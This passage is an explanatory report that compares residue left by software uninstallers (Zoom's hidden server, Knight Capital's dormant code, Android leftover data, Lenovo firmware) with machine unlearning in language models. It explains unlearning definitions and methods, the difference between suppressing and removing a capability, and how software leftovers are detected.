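# Leftover software after uninstalling, and how to verify that unlearning has removed a capability from an AI model

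## What does it mean to remove a program, or to make a model unlearn?

Uninstalling takes a program off a computer. Similarly, machine unlearning is an attempt to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some material, such as one person's records or a copyrighted book. In safety work, the aim is usually to remove a capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Both operations can leave residue. Uninstalled programs often leave files, settings or background processes on the machine, and knowledge that researchers have tried to train out of a model often turns up again.

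The similarity between uninstalling a program and making a model unlearn is a hypothesis, and we need experiments to test how far it holds. To work out what it predicts, we need to know what each kind of removal does.

### What an uninstaller removes

A desktop program usually has several parts. It has an executable, which is the file the computer runs when someone opens the program, and it usually needs libraries, which are files of ready-made code that several programs may share. Its settings are stored in configuration files or, on Windows, in a central database called the registry. The program also writes documents, caches and logs as people use it. Some programs also install a background service, which can start when the computer boots and shows no user interface, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to Windows Service Applications*. Others add a scheduled task, an instruction to the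 operating system to run something at a set time.

An uninstaller works from a list of these parts. The installer records the files it copies and the settings it changes, and the uninstaller later undoes those entries in reverse order. Inno Setup is a tool for building Windows installers. According to its *Appending to Existing Uninstall Logs*, if someone has installed the same program several times, the uninstaller undoes the latest installation first. Windows also has its own installer service, which manages software as components. A component can be a file, a group of related files, a registry key, or a shortcut. According to Microsoft's *Windows Installer Components*, the service tracks every component by an identifier and keeps only one copy of each on the machine, however many programs use it. It therefore has to count the programs that use each component. If two programs need the same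 library, uninstalling one should leave the library in place for the other.

The list also limits what the uninstaller removes, because it leaves out files that the program created after installation. Revenera's *Removing Files that Were Created by Your Product*, part of the manual for the installer-building tool InstallShield, describes such files as the user's own data, which is kept by default. Inno Setup's *[UninstallDelete] section* lets a developer name extra files for deletion, but warns against deleting everything in the program's folder. Users may keep their own work there, and anyone who had installed the program into the Windows folder by mistake would lose the other files in that folder too. On Debian Linux, the manual page *dpkg(1)* describes a "remove" command that keeps configuration files in case the user reinstalls the program later, and a "purge" command that deletes them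 too. Configuration files can do more than store preferences. The sample list in *deb-conffiles(5)* (2025) includes a file in the folder for jobs that run every day.

So a fair amount of software residue is intentional. Even when it is accidental, each part has a name and a location, so anyone with a complete list can check the parts one by one.

### What training puts into a model

A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, it processes a large amount of text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicted each actual next token. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this training for a shorter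 time on selected text, and most unlearning methods for language models are forms of fine-tuning.

This process does not store each fact in a particular place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods, describes facts as entangled with other things the model has learned and shared across many contexts, so changing one may disturb unrelated facts. A weight is like a software library that nearly every program on the machine uses, with no counter to track which programs use it.

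The person doing the unlearning works from two collections of examples rather than a list of parts. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it must keep.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The cleanest way to make a model forget is to train it again from scratch without the forget set, and that gives the strictest definition its standard. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end in different models. The definition therefore compares distributions of models. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, state it in this form:

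$$R_A(D,\,A(D),\,D_f) \;=_d\; A(D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $A$ is the training procedure. $R_A$ is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the finished model $A(D)$, and $=_d$ means "has the same distribution as". An unlearning procedure is exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as retraining on the remaining data, so no test of the weights could distinguish the two procedures. This requires far more than giving the same answers to a list of questions, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes in its statement of the definition.

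Liu and colleagues give two cautions. First, a useless model can satisfy the definition. If the training procedure always returned the same constant function, unlearning would be exact but the model would be worthless, so performance on the retained data has to count as well. Second, a model that never saw task A may still do fairly well at it because it learned a related task B, so worse performance on the forgotten material is not always better. If a model that knows B performs at pure chance on A, someone has evidently tampered with it.

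Exact unlearning is possible if the developer plans for it before training. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes a scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the computation needed to retrain them all. The other models were never trained on the record, so nobody needs to test whether they retain it. This separation resembles software that keeps each part in its own folder. However, large language models owe much of their ability to being trained as a single model on all the data, and Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead of SISA prohibitive at that scale.

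Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close. One common version borrows its measure of closeness from differential privacy, a theory of how much a result may reveal about any single record. Write $\theta_u$ for an unlearned model and $\theta_r$ for a retrained one. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta,$$

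and the same must hold with $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ exchanged. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. Then any property that 10% of retrained models have can occur in at most about 11% of unlearned ones. For large language models this is mostly an ideal, since the methods in everyday use come with no proven value of $\varepsilon$ at all.

### Three common methods

In the formulas below, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $p_0$ is the same probability for the model before unlearning. Papers on these methods often call that starting model the "reference model". This is confusing because in testing, the term means a model trained in the same way but without the forget set, which is how this report uses it from here on.

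**Gradient difference** minimises

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

It directly lowers the model's output probabilities for the forget-set text and keeps them high for the retain-set text, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second aim.

The first term on its own is gradient ascent, which tries to approximately undo training by raising the loss on examples where training lowered it. Ascent computes new steps from the finished model, whereas an uninstaller reverses the changes recorded in its log. Shankar and colleagues conclude that these new steps leave the underlying representations largely intact. Ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues,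 2024) analyzes a simple classifier and finds that ascent pushes just as hard on an example the model has already forgotten. In the paper's experiments on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 fictional authors, plain ascent soon ruined the whole model, leaving it producing gibberish.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their remedy:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

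NPO also lowers the probability of the forget-set text, but it measures the fall against the starting model and makes smaller updates as the fall grows. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = p_\theta/p_0$ is the ratio of the text's current probability to its starting probability. At the start $r = 1$, so the factor is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than it was. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues usually combined NPO with a retain term, and report the first reasonable results at forgetting half of the TOFU data, where earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

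A remaining difficulty is that probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of the target sentence raises the probability of others. Shankar and colleagues point out that these may include close paraphrases of the target.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, its representation at that layer. RMU picks a layer $\ell$ and minimises a loss that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes essentially as follows:

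$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \big\|M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_r) - M_0^{(\ell)}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

$M^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the representation of text $x$ at layer $\ell$, either in the model being changed or in the starting model $M_0$; $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length one, and the number $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. RMU moves the representations of forget-set text towards this meaningless target and keeps those of retain-set text where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used methods, gives the example of a person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. RMU pushes the representation of every token in such a passage towards the same random vector, which leaves the later layers with little useful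 information.

None of the three formulas has a term for the weights that store the fact, wherever they are. Each formula rewards the model for behaving differently on certain text, either in its output or internally, and leaves gradient descent to find a change in the weights that achieves this.

### Removing data and removing a capability

People ask for unlearning with two aims. Someone whose medical records went into a training set wants the influence of those records gone. A laboratory worried about biological weapons wants the model to be unable to help with them, and cares little which documents the model learned from.

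Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have blurred the two aims and so overused the word "unlearning". They would keep the term for the first aim, where researchers specify the forget set precisely and judge success by how closely the model matches one retrained without that set. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, and RMU as obfuscation.

The retraining standard compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data, so an unlearned model must lose any capability that depended on those data, even one its owner would like to keep. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without the right to use them, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to unlearn those solutions. A model that refuses to answer the questions in that collection would pass a simple test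 of forgetting. But a model retrained without the collection would also be worse at other mathematics. If the unlearned model keeps the extra skill, the data still affect it, and unlearning has failed by this standard.

The same standard can also allow knowledge to remain. If the rest of the training data contains duplicates or paraphrases of the deleted text, the retrained model will still learn its contents, and a correctly unlearned model should retain them too. That may be acceptable for a privacy or copyright request, but it would be a failure for a request about weapons.

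*Position* argues persuasively that a low score on a set of questions does not establish that a model resembles a retrained one. The strict definition is harder to apply to safety work, where nobody can list the documents behind a dangerous skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) instead uses multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers assembled a forget set for biology from relevant scientific papers, as a sample of the subject, so the unlearning did not delete known training examples. It had to generalise from the papers to questions it had not used. In the first version of the work, they tested a forerunner of RMU called CUT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to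 57.0%.

Including everything that teaches the skill in the forget set combines the two aims. A model trained without that data then provides the missing standard. But somebody has to decide where the skill ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry as well, and no property of the training data determines the answer. They accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use comes with a qualifier and a stated guarantee, which seems a sensible compromise because the broader usage is already well established.

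### Suppression and removal, and the units for measuring them

With either aim, the material can stop appearing because it has been suppressed or because it has been removed. Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge but still holds it in a form that someone could recover. Removal means that the knowledge is no more recoverable than from a comparable model that never learned it. On a computer, suppression is like deleting a program's desktop shortcut, while removal is like deleting the program itself, and you can see which has happened by looking at the disk. The CUT result above is compatible with either, because it comes from an output test, which uses only the model's answers or the probabilities it gives them. A model may score near 25% because it has lost the biology or because something now prevents it from using the biology in its answers.

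Removal is defined by comparison with a model that never learned the material. A model that never studied dangerous biology still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and probably more from general knowledge, so a model that has unlearned the subject does not have to score lower than that.

Experiments on the difference report results in a few common units. The first is log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text. If an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.2, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is convenient for long answers, whose probabilities can have dozens of zeros after the decimal point.

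This scale is measured in nats, and each nat lower makes the answer about 2.7 times less probable. If unlearning moves the answer from −2.30 to −3.30, its probability drops from 0.1 to about 0.037. A drop of ten nats would make it about 22,000 times less probable. Even then, the text may remain far more likely than a random string of the same length, which is one reason why a model's failure to produce it in ordinary use is weak evidence that it has been unlearned.

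AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen item from the other. Suppose two forgotten passages score 0.9 and 0.4 on some measure of familiarity, and two comparable passages that the model never saw score 0.6 and 0.1. The forgotten passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the score does not separate the groups, which is the result to hope for after unlearning if the groups are well matched. A value of 0 would not be better, because every forgotten passage would look less familiar than every unseen one, and an investigator could identify all the forgotten passages by their low scores.

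## What do uninstallers leave behind, and how does it come to run again?

Uninstallers mostly leave behind settings, logs and shared libraries, and sometimes a background service. Most of these leftovers do nothing unless other software reads or starts them, so how much one matters depends on what could still trigger it. Documented triggers include a click on a web link, a reused setting, a newly installed app and the computer's start-up routine.

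### A background service that outlived its app

In July 2018, Zoom updated its video-meeting app for Mac computers. Apple had changed its Safari browser so that clicking a meeting link now brought up a box asking whether the page could open Zoom. A later complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc*, alleges that the update avoided this box by secretly installing a second program, ZoomOpener, which ran in the background. When someone clicked a meeting link, ZoomOpener opened Zoom without asking and joined the meeting. It also switched on the webcam unless the user had changed the default settings.

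ZoomOpener was a web server, a program that waits for requests and acts on them. It accepted requests only from the Mac it ran on, but any website open in the user's browser could send one. Deleting the Zoom app left a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and the server kept running. The clean-up command in Rapid7's *Zoom Video Snooping Security Flaw (CVE-2019-13450)* (2019), a security company's account of the case, deletes that folder.

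The server, ZoomOpener, could also reinstall the app without asking if someone who had deleted Zoom later clicked on a meeting link or visited a page with a Zoom meeting embedded in it. The FTC (2020) put the number of users who had received the server at 3.8 million. That figure includes people who kept Zoom, so fewer had a leftover server.

The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh reported the webcam problem to Zoom on 26 March 2019. According to his account, quoted in *Zoom Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2019), Zoom took ten days to confirm the problem and held its first meeting about a repair on 11 June, shortly before Leitschuh's 90-day deadline for going public. He published his findings on 8 July.

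According to Rapid7, an attacker could use the leftover server to run code on the Mac, and another security team had privately found a way to do it in March. Rapid7 added this soon after first writing that nobody had shown how it could be done, though it had warned even then that a program left listening always gives attackers something extra to try.

This second flaw, CVE-2019-13567, affected only people who had partly uninstalled Zoom. According to *CVE-2019-13567* in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, it applies when ZoomOpener is running but the Zoom app is missing or cannot be opened. The FTC complaint suggests why. ZoomOpener downloaded and installed software without properly checking that it came from a trusted source. If a Mac had a working copy of Zoom, ZoomOpener opened it. Otherwise, ZoomOpener tried to download one,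 and an attacker could make it download something else.

Zoom's own repair was also least useful to people who had deleted the app, because they do not usually install updates for it. The repair was an update, released on 9 July, that removed the server and added a menu option for uninstalling the app with all its components. A day later Apple removed the server through an automatic update. Naked Security's *Apple quietly removes Zoom’s hidden web server from Macs* (2019) says Apple did this because Zoom's update would miss people who had already deleted the app. Apple used its Malware Removal Tool, the part of the Mac's operating system that deletes known malicious software. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has pushed an update to MRT to remove Zoom’s hidden web server* (2019) describes this as apparently the first known use of the tool on a product that was vulnerable rather than malicious.

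Even then, some copies survived. Other companies distributed Zoom under their own names, and *Zoom RCE vulnerability also affects RingCentral and Zhumu* (Fortuna, 2019) reports that two of these versions had the same flaw. Apple had to send out another update to remove the software they had installed. A removal tool that searches for a program by name can easily miss the same code under a different name.

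### A shared component that the installer keeps

ZoomOpener stayed because deleting the app did not include deleting it. On Windows, files often stay even though the installer has them on its list, because it keeps them in case another program needs them.

Suppose a photo editor and a scanning program share a library for reading images, so Windows Installer's count of the programs using it is two. When someone uninstalls the photo editor, the count falls to one and the library stays. When they uninstall the scanning program too, the count reaches zero and Windows Installer deletes the library. This works as long as every installation adds one to the count and every uninstallation subtracts one.

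Windows also keeps an older set of counts in a part of the registry called SharedDLLs, and installers other than Windows Installer may have raised them. Microsoft's *Removing Stranded Files*, a troubleshooting page for developers whose uninstallers leave files behind, lists these earlier counts among the causes. If the main file of a component already has a count there, Windows Installer may leave the whole component in place. For a component in the Windows System folder, an earlier count on any of its files is enough. The count does not show whether the program that raised it still exists, so if an uninstaller failed to lower it, the library can stay on the disk indefinitely.

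Microsoft lists three other causes. Windows Installer correctly leaves a component in place if the developer marked it as permanent or if Windows protects the file as part of the operating system. In the third case, the developer left the component's identifier blank, probably by mistake, so Windows Installer can't track it.

One easily overlooked cause is making a feature depend on a condition that is true during installation but false during uninstallation. For example, a developer might want to install a driver only on machines that do not have one. By the time the user uninstalls the program, the machine has the driver because the program installed it. The condition is now false, so the uninstaller skips the driver.

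Unlike ZoomOpener, a leftover library cannot start by itself. It runs only when another program loads it, and it is kept in case one needs to. Deleting a library that is still in use can break another program, while keeping an unneeded one usually just takes up a little disk space. So it makes sense for Windows Installer to keep a file when the records are unclear, even though this means some unneeded files will remain. But someone who later finds the file cannot tell by looking at it whether another program needs it or an old count is wrong.

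### Retired code and a reused switch

Old code can also stay in place because nobody gets round to deleting it. One unusually well-documented case of retired code starting to run again is the accident on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The accident began with an incomplete replacement of code, not a failed uninstallation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and settled with the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

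According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a system called SMARS to send customers' orders to the market, splitting them into smaller orders where necessary. An old function called Power Peg also split orders, and it relied on a running count of the shares traded to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg then had no way to stop, but nobody noticed because Knight was no longer using it.

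In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange to launch a programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg in SMARS, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker sent with each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

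On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order, in 154 stocks and for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in positions it did not want and lost over $460 million on them.

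Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight employees before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

One of Knight's first attempts at a repair made the problem worse. Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and only the new code had kept the flag from starting Power Peg, so Power Peg now started on those servers too. The SEC does not explain whether the old code had been there all along or came back when Knight restored an earlier version of the software.

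Power Peg had sat unused for nine years. It worked when Knight retired it, but one later change removed its means of stopping and another gave its old switch a new use, which together made it dangerous. An inspector who looked at the code in 2004 could reasonably have called it harmless. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken count, and that a simple double-check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the accident. The settlement announcement (SEC, 2013) included a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the cost of the accident.

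### Data that another app inherits

Leftovers can do harm even if they contain no code. Uninstalled programs also leave behind passwords, permissions and records of what the user did, which another program may obtain.

On a desktop computer, such data still belong to the person who used the program. *Life after App Uninstallation*, a study Zhang, Ying and colleagues presented in 2016, explains why Android phones are different. Android treats each app as a separate user with its own identification number, and blocks its access to other apps' private data. Uninstalling the app deletes that user and the app's private folder. However, apps also store data with Android's system services, the shared programs that manage passwords, printing, downloads and so on. Each service had to delete these data itself, and some deleted only part of them or none.

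The leftover data then belonged to a user that no longer existed. Android still protected the data by checking labels such as the app's identification number or name, and it assumed that a label always referred to the same app. But after an app was uninstalled, a new one could end up with its label, and Android would then treat the new app as the owner of the old app's data.

The researchers read the code of 122 services in Android 5.0.1 and found 12 kinds of leftover data. They count 11 of these as exploitable in the paper's conclusion but report 12 vulnerabilities in its abstract. Two affected only earlier versions, because Google had already fixed them in Android 5. The attacks needed a malicious app on the phone, but the app needed no special privileges.

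These leftovers could expose users' accounts and private data. In one experiment, a malicious app took over the login details that a deleted e-mail app had stored, and the researchers used them to get into the user's Yahoo, Gmail and Microsoft accounts. In another, a new app automatically took the place of a deleted spelling checker and received everything the user typed, including passwords and card numbers. A permission left behind by a malicious app also gave access to e-mails in Yahoo Mail and bank statements in the Chase app when the user installed those apps later.

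The researchers could not exploit one leftover, a kind of token that lets one app act in another's name. Android kept the token after uninstallation but disabled it. This is closer to suppression than to removal, but it stopped the attack in this case.

Zhang and colleagues then tried eight of the attacks on ten phones and tablets from several manufacturers. Some devices lacked the features involved, which left 65 valid attempts, of which 54 (83%) succeeded. The two fixes in Android 5 stopped ten of the other 11, and a change by Samsung stopped the last. So manufacturers' own versions of Android offered little extra protection. The success rate applies once someone has set up the right conditions, so it doesn't show how often real users lost data this way. The researchers also examined 2,373 popular free apps and found 131 that could leave account details exposed and 16 spelling checkers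 that another app could replace.

Google acknowledged all the findings and rated seven of them as medium-priority vulnerabilities. The same version of Android that fixed two of the problems also introduced a new one of the same kind, in a service that unlocks the screen automatically in trusted places. That leftover did no harm at the time because only apps approved as part of the system could use it. But like Power Peg, it was safe only while something else stayed the same, and the researchers point out that it could become dangerous if Google relaxed the restriction.

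### Restoration from firmware

Sometimes a program comes back from the computer's firmware even though no trace of it remains on the disk. Firmware is software stored on a chip on the main board, and it starts the machine before the operating system loads. Reinstalling the operating system normally leaves the firmware unchanged.

In 2015, firmware allowed software from the computer maker Lenovo to survive a clean installation of Windows. According to PCWorld, the firmware of dozens of Lenovo's consumer models contained a feature called Lenovo Service Engine. After the owner wiped the disk and installed a fresh copy of Windows, the firmware supplied a program that Windows ran as it started, which led to the automatic download of Lenovo's software and services. Microsoft permitted this practice and provided a mechanism for it, the Windows Platform Binary Table.

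The restored software updated drivers and preinstalled apps, and sent data about the system to a Lenovo server. Lenovo said the data did not identify anyone personally. In spring 2015, an independent researcher found a security flaw in how Lenovo had built the feature. Microsoft responded with security guidelines for programs that use the mechanism, and Lenovo Service Engine did not meet them. Lenovo left it out of computers shipped after June, released a tool to disable it, and on 31 July published a firmware update to remove it from existing machines.

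An uninstaller inside Windows could have deleted the downloaded software, but the firmware could put it back. Only a change to the firmware could remove the source. Even a perfect inspection of the disk between the clean installation and the first start of Windows would have missed the cause, because the disk contained nothing from Lenovo at that point. PCWorld also raised the possibility that other manufacturers were using the same mechanism and had avoided attention because nobody had found a security flaw in their versions.

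### How often do leftovers do harm?

These cases became known because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary uninstallations. A 2022 test for the German magazine *PC Magazin* gives a more typical picture. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that evaluates security software, uninstalled 16 popular antivirus programs, which are harder to remove than most software because they are deeply integrated into Windows.

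AV-Comparatives' *Uninstalling antivirus programs* reports that the standard uninstallers removed most of the products almost completely, but some products left registry entries and files totaling up to 600 MB. One reason was that antivirus programs often install other software, such as a browser or a password manager, and the uninstaller sometimes removed only the main program. Every vendor except Avira and TotalAV also offered a separate removal tool, which helped delete what the standard uninstaller had missed.

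The introduction to the laboratory's report, which Gandalf_The_Grey reposted on the MalwareTips forum, describes problems that such leftovers can cause. Windows may show an error message when it tries to start a program that is no longer there. Some antivirus programs also refuse to install if they find any trace of a competitor, so a leftover can block an installation even if it never runs again.

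AV-Comparatives measured what remained on the disk, but the size of a leftover is a poor measure of its danger. The 600 MB is less striking given that Microsoft's own Defender antivirus takes up about 400 MB even when switched off. The leftover that let a new Android app read everything the user typed was a single entry in a settings database.

*How Important Is a Clean Uninstall?*, an article on the computer advice site Ask Leo!, argues that leftovers from uninstalled software rarely matter. Unused registry entries do not noticeably slow a computer down, and leftover files seldom take up much space. Cleaning tools may delete a component that another program needs, and in rare cases they leave a computer unable to start. The article says that slowness and instability from years of installing and uninstalling software are much less of a problem than they used to be.

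The article relies on one adviser's experience, and nobody seems to have counted how often leftovers cause harm. Still, its view agrees with the antivirus test, and it is probably right about most files, because a settings file does nothing once the only program that read it is gone. The article recommends reinstalling Windows as the most thorough clean-up, which would usually work but would not have removed Lenovo's software. Its general advice is to ignore leftovers unless you are tracking down a specific problem. That is sensible for old settings and caches, but less safe for a program that still runs in the background. A Mac owner who followed the same advice in early 2019 would have left ZoomOpener running.

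## How are software leftovers found, and what do the checks miss?

The four common ways to look for what a program has left behind are to go through the uninstaller's own list, compare the system before installation and after removal, watch what is running, and read the source code. Each method misses a different kind of leftover, so a clean result means little unless you know which method produced it. The best measurements of how much a check can miss come from research on debloating, the automatic removal of unneeded code from a program that stays in use.

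### The uninstaller's list

The quickest check is whether every file on the list of installed files is gone. On Debian Linux, `dpkg-query -L` lists the files that came with a package. Its manual page, *dpkg-query(1)*, warns that the list omits extra files that the package's installation scripts create. The list also omits files that the program creates later. *dpkg -L dpkg-query -L do not find all the files* (2005), a Debian mailing list thread, explains that the package's maintainer has to arrange for their removal. If the maintainer forgets one, the uninstaller leaves it behind, and anyone who checks the result against the same list won't look for it.

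Lists can also be wrong about the things they cover. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to check that your Mac is free of Zoom* points out that a Mac's record of installations may include an update that never finished installing. When a user deleted an app that had permission to use the camera, the app disappeared from the Mac's list of permissions, but the permission stayed in a database and came back if the user reinstalled the app. To withdraw it, the user had to reinstall the app, untick the permission and then uninstall the app again.

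The article lists 14 folder names to look for when checking for the ZoomOpener server and its renamed versions. A match does not always mean the server is installed, because some people had created a locked file with one of those names to stop it from installing itself.

### Comparing snapshots

Comparing snapshots of a system can find files that are on no list. Debian's *piuparts* sets up a minimal copy of Debian, installs a package, purges it, and reports every file that has appeared, disappeared or changed. On 4 November 2026, Debian's *stable2sid statistics* included 7,503 packages that had passed this kind of test even though their logs contained "unowned" files (files that no package lists as its own) after the purge. Debian also runs a stricter test that is supposed to fail packages for leftovers. Three weeks later, its *sid-strict statistics* included 1,022 packages that had passed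 with such files in their logs, presumably because the test allows exceptions.

Some exceptions are necessary because a computer's files change even when nobody installs anything. By default, piuparts ignores files that change with every installation and anything left in the temporary files folder. Other changes still get through, and Debian's *Packages with unowned files after purge in sid* warns of false positives, including a group of files caused by a different package.

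Adegbehingbe and Jones (2019), in *Improved Decay Tolerant Inference of Previously Uninstalled Computer Applications*, used a control to filter out unrelated changes. On one copy of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can be copied and paused), they installed, opened, closed and uninstalled a program, then restarted the machine. At each stage they left an identical copy running untouched for the same time, and discarded any change that appeared on both. The untouched copy has much the same role as a reference model in tests of unlearning. They tested 16 Windows programs this way, on up to three versions of Windows.

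The researchers wanted to detect programs that someone had already uninstalled. This is possible because deleting a file usually frees its space on the disk without wiping the contents, so fragments survive until something overwrites them. They tested their catalogue of fragments on a practice data set that simulates a month of office work, in which one employee's computer had a keystroke-recording program for two days. On the final disk image, they matched 308 blocks of data from that program. An earlier method, which catalogued only files with the program's name in their path, had matched 20. A bigger catalogue naturally produces more matches, but the researchers also reviewed the files by hand and judged that they came from the programs. An ordinary comparison of file listings would have missed all these fragments.

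A snapshot can show only what the investigator records. *Diskprints*, a project of the US standards agency NIST, records the Windows registry and the contents of memory as well as files, but it would not cover a source in the firmware, like Lenovo's. The method also needs a snapshot from before the installation, which few computer owners have. It shows that a file is present but not what it does, although piuparts goes a little further by running any scheduled jobs that remain after removal and checking their output.

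### Watching what runs

Another check lists the programs that are running or waiting for network connections. Adegbehingbe and Jones mention Process Monitor, a Windows tool that shows activity in files, the registry and running programs as it happens. This suits leftovers that are always active, like ZoomOpener. The problem is common enough that Debian's *bug templates* include one for packages whose processes keep running after removal.

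Watching a running system does not reveal dormant code. Knight Capital's Power Peg did nothing for nine years, and someone watching the servers before the accident would have seen no sign of it. Watching for longer helps only if the trigger occurs in that time. Some triggers need several steps. On older versions of Android, a new app could obtain a deleted app's encryption keys only if the phone had restarted and then assigned the new app the deleted app's identification number.

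### Reading the source code

Zhang and colleagues found the leftovers in Android by reading its source code, which contains the instructions for dormant cases as well as active ones. They manually checked 96 system services and 26 services in preinstalled apps. Services usually keep each app's data separate, so the researchers looked for the files, databases and labelled structures that hold it. They then checked whether each service responded when Android sent notice that an app had been removed. The download service did not respond to the notice, so all its records stayed. The printing service responded but kept its records of failed print jobs.

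The flaw in the account service was harder to catch because the service did have code for deleting passwords. It deleted them only if no other installed app claimed to handle the same type of account. Otherwise, it made the other app their new owner. When the researchers found a possible weakness like this, they tested it with different sequences of installing, uninstalling and restarting. The reading and experiments took six person-months.

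The researchers considered automatic analysis but decided against it. Static analysis examines code without running it, but most existing tools were built to study apps and relied on a simplified picture of Android, the system under investigation. Many services also mixed two programming languages. Dynamic analysis observes code as it runs, so the researchers would first have had to work out by hand every event that might expose a leftover, including combinations of flaws in several services. There were so few services that reading their code was more practical. This judgement applied to the tools of 2016, but any method that relies on running the code has the same difficulty in identifying the events that expose leftovers.

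Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed complicated cases. Nobody knows how many kinds of leftover data there were in total, so we can't say how well their method worked. Measuring that requires a set of programs whose leftovers are already known.

### Measuring the errors against a known answer

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) made such a set by hand in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*. They took 11 programs of roughly 5,700 to 80,000 lines and chose one function of each to keep. For the web server nginx, this was sending fixed web pages. For mkdir, which creates folders, it was creating a folder with given access permissions, so the option for creating nested folders could be removed.

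Two of the researchers independently cut down every program. They first removed the branches for unwanted options from the main routine, then followed each remaining function to decide whether its code served the chosen purpose, handled errors or made the program faster. They repeated this several times. Their agreement averaged about 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the lowest score for any program was 0.84. The finished versions kept 36% to 92% of the original lines.

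With these versions as the standard, a tool can make two kinds of error. Let $O$ be the code in the original program, $N$ the code that the hand-made version keeps, and $K$ the code that the tool keeps. Then

$$\text{false removal} = \frac{|N \setminus K|}{|N|} \times 100, \qquad \text{false retention} = \frac{|K \setminus N|}{|O \setminus N|} \times 100.$$

False removal is the percentage of needed code that the tool cut, and false retention is the percentage of unneeded code that it left in.

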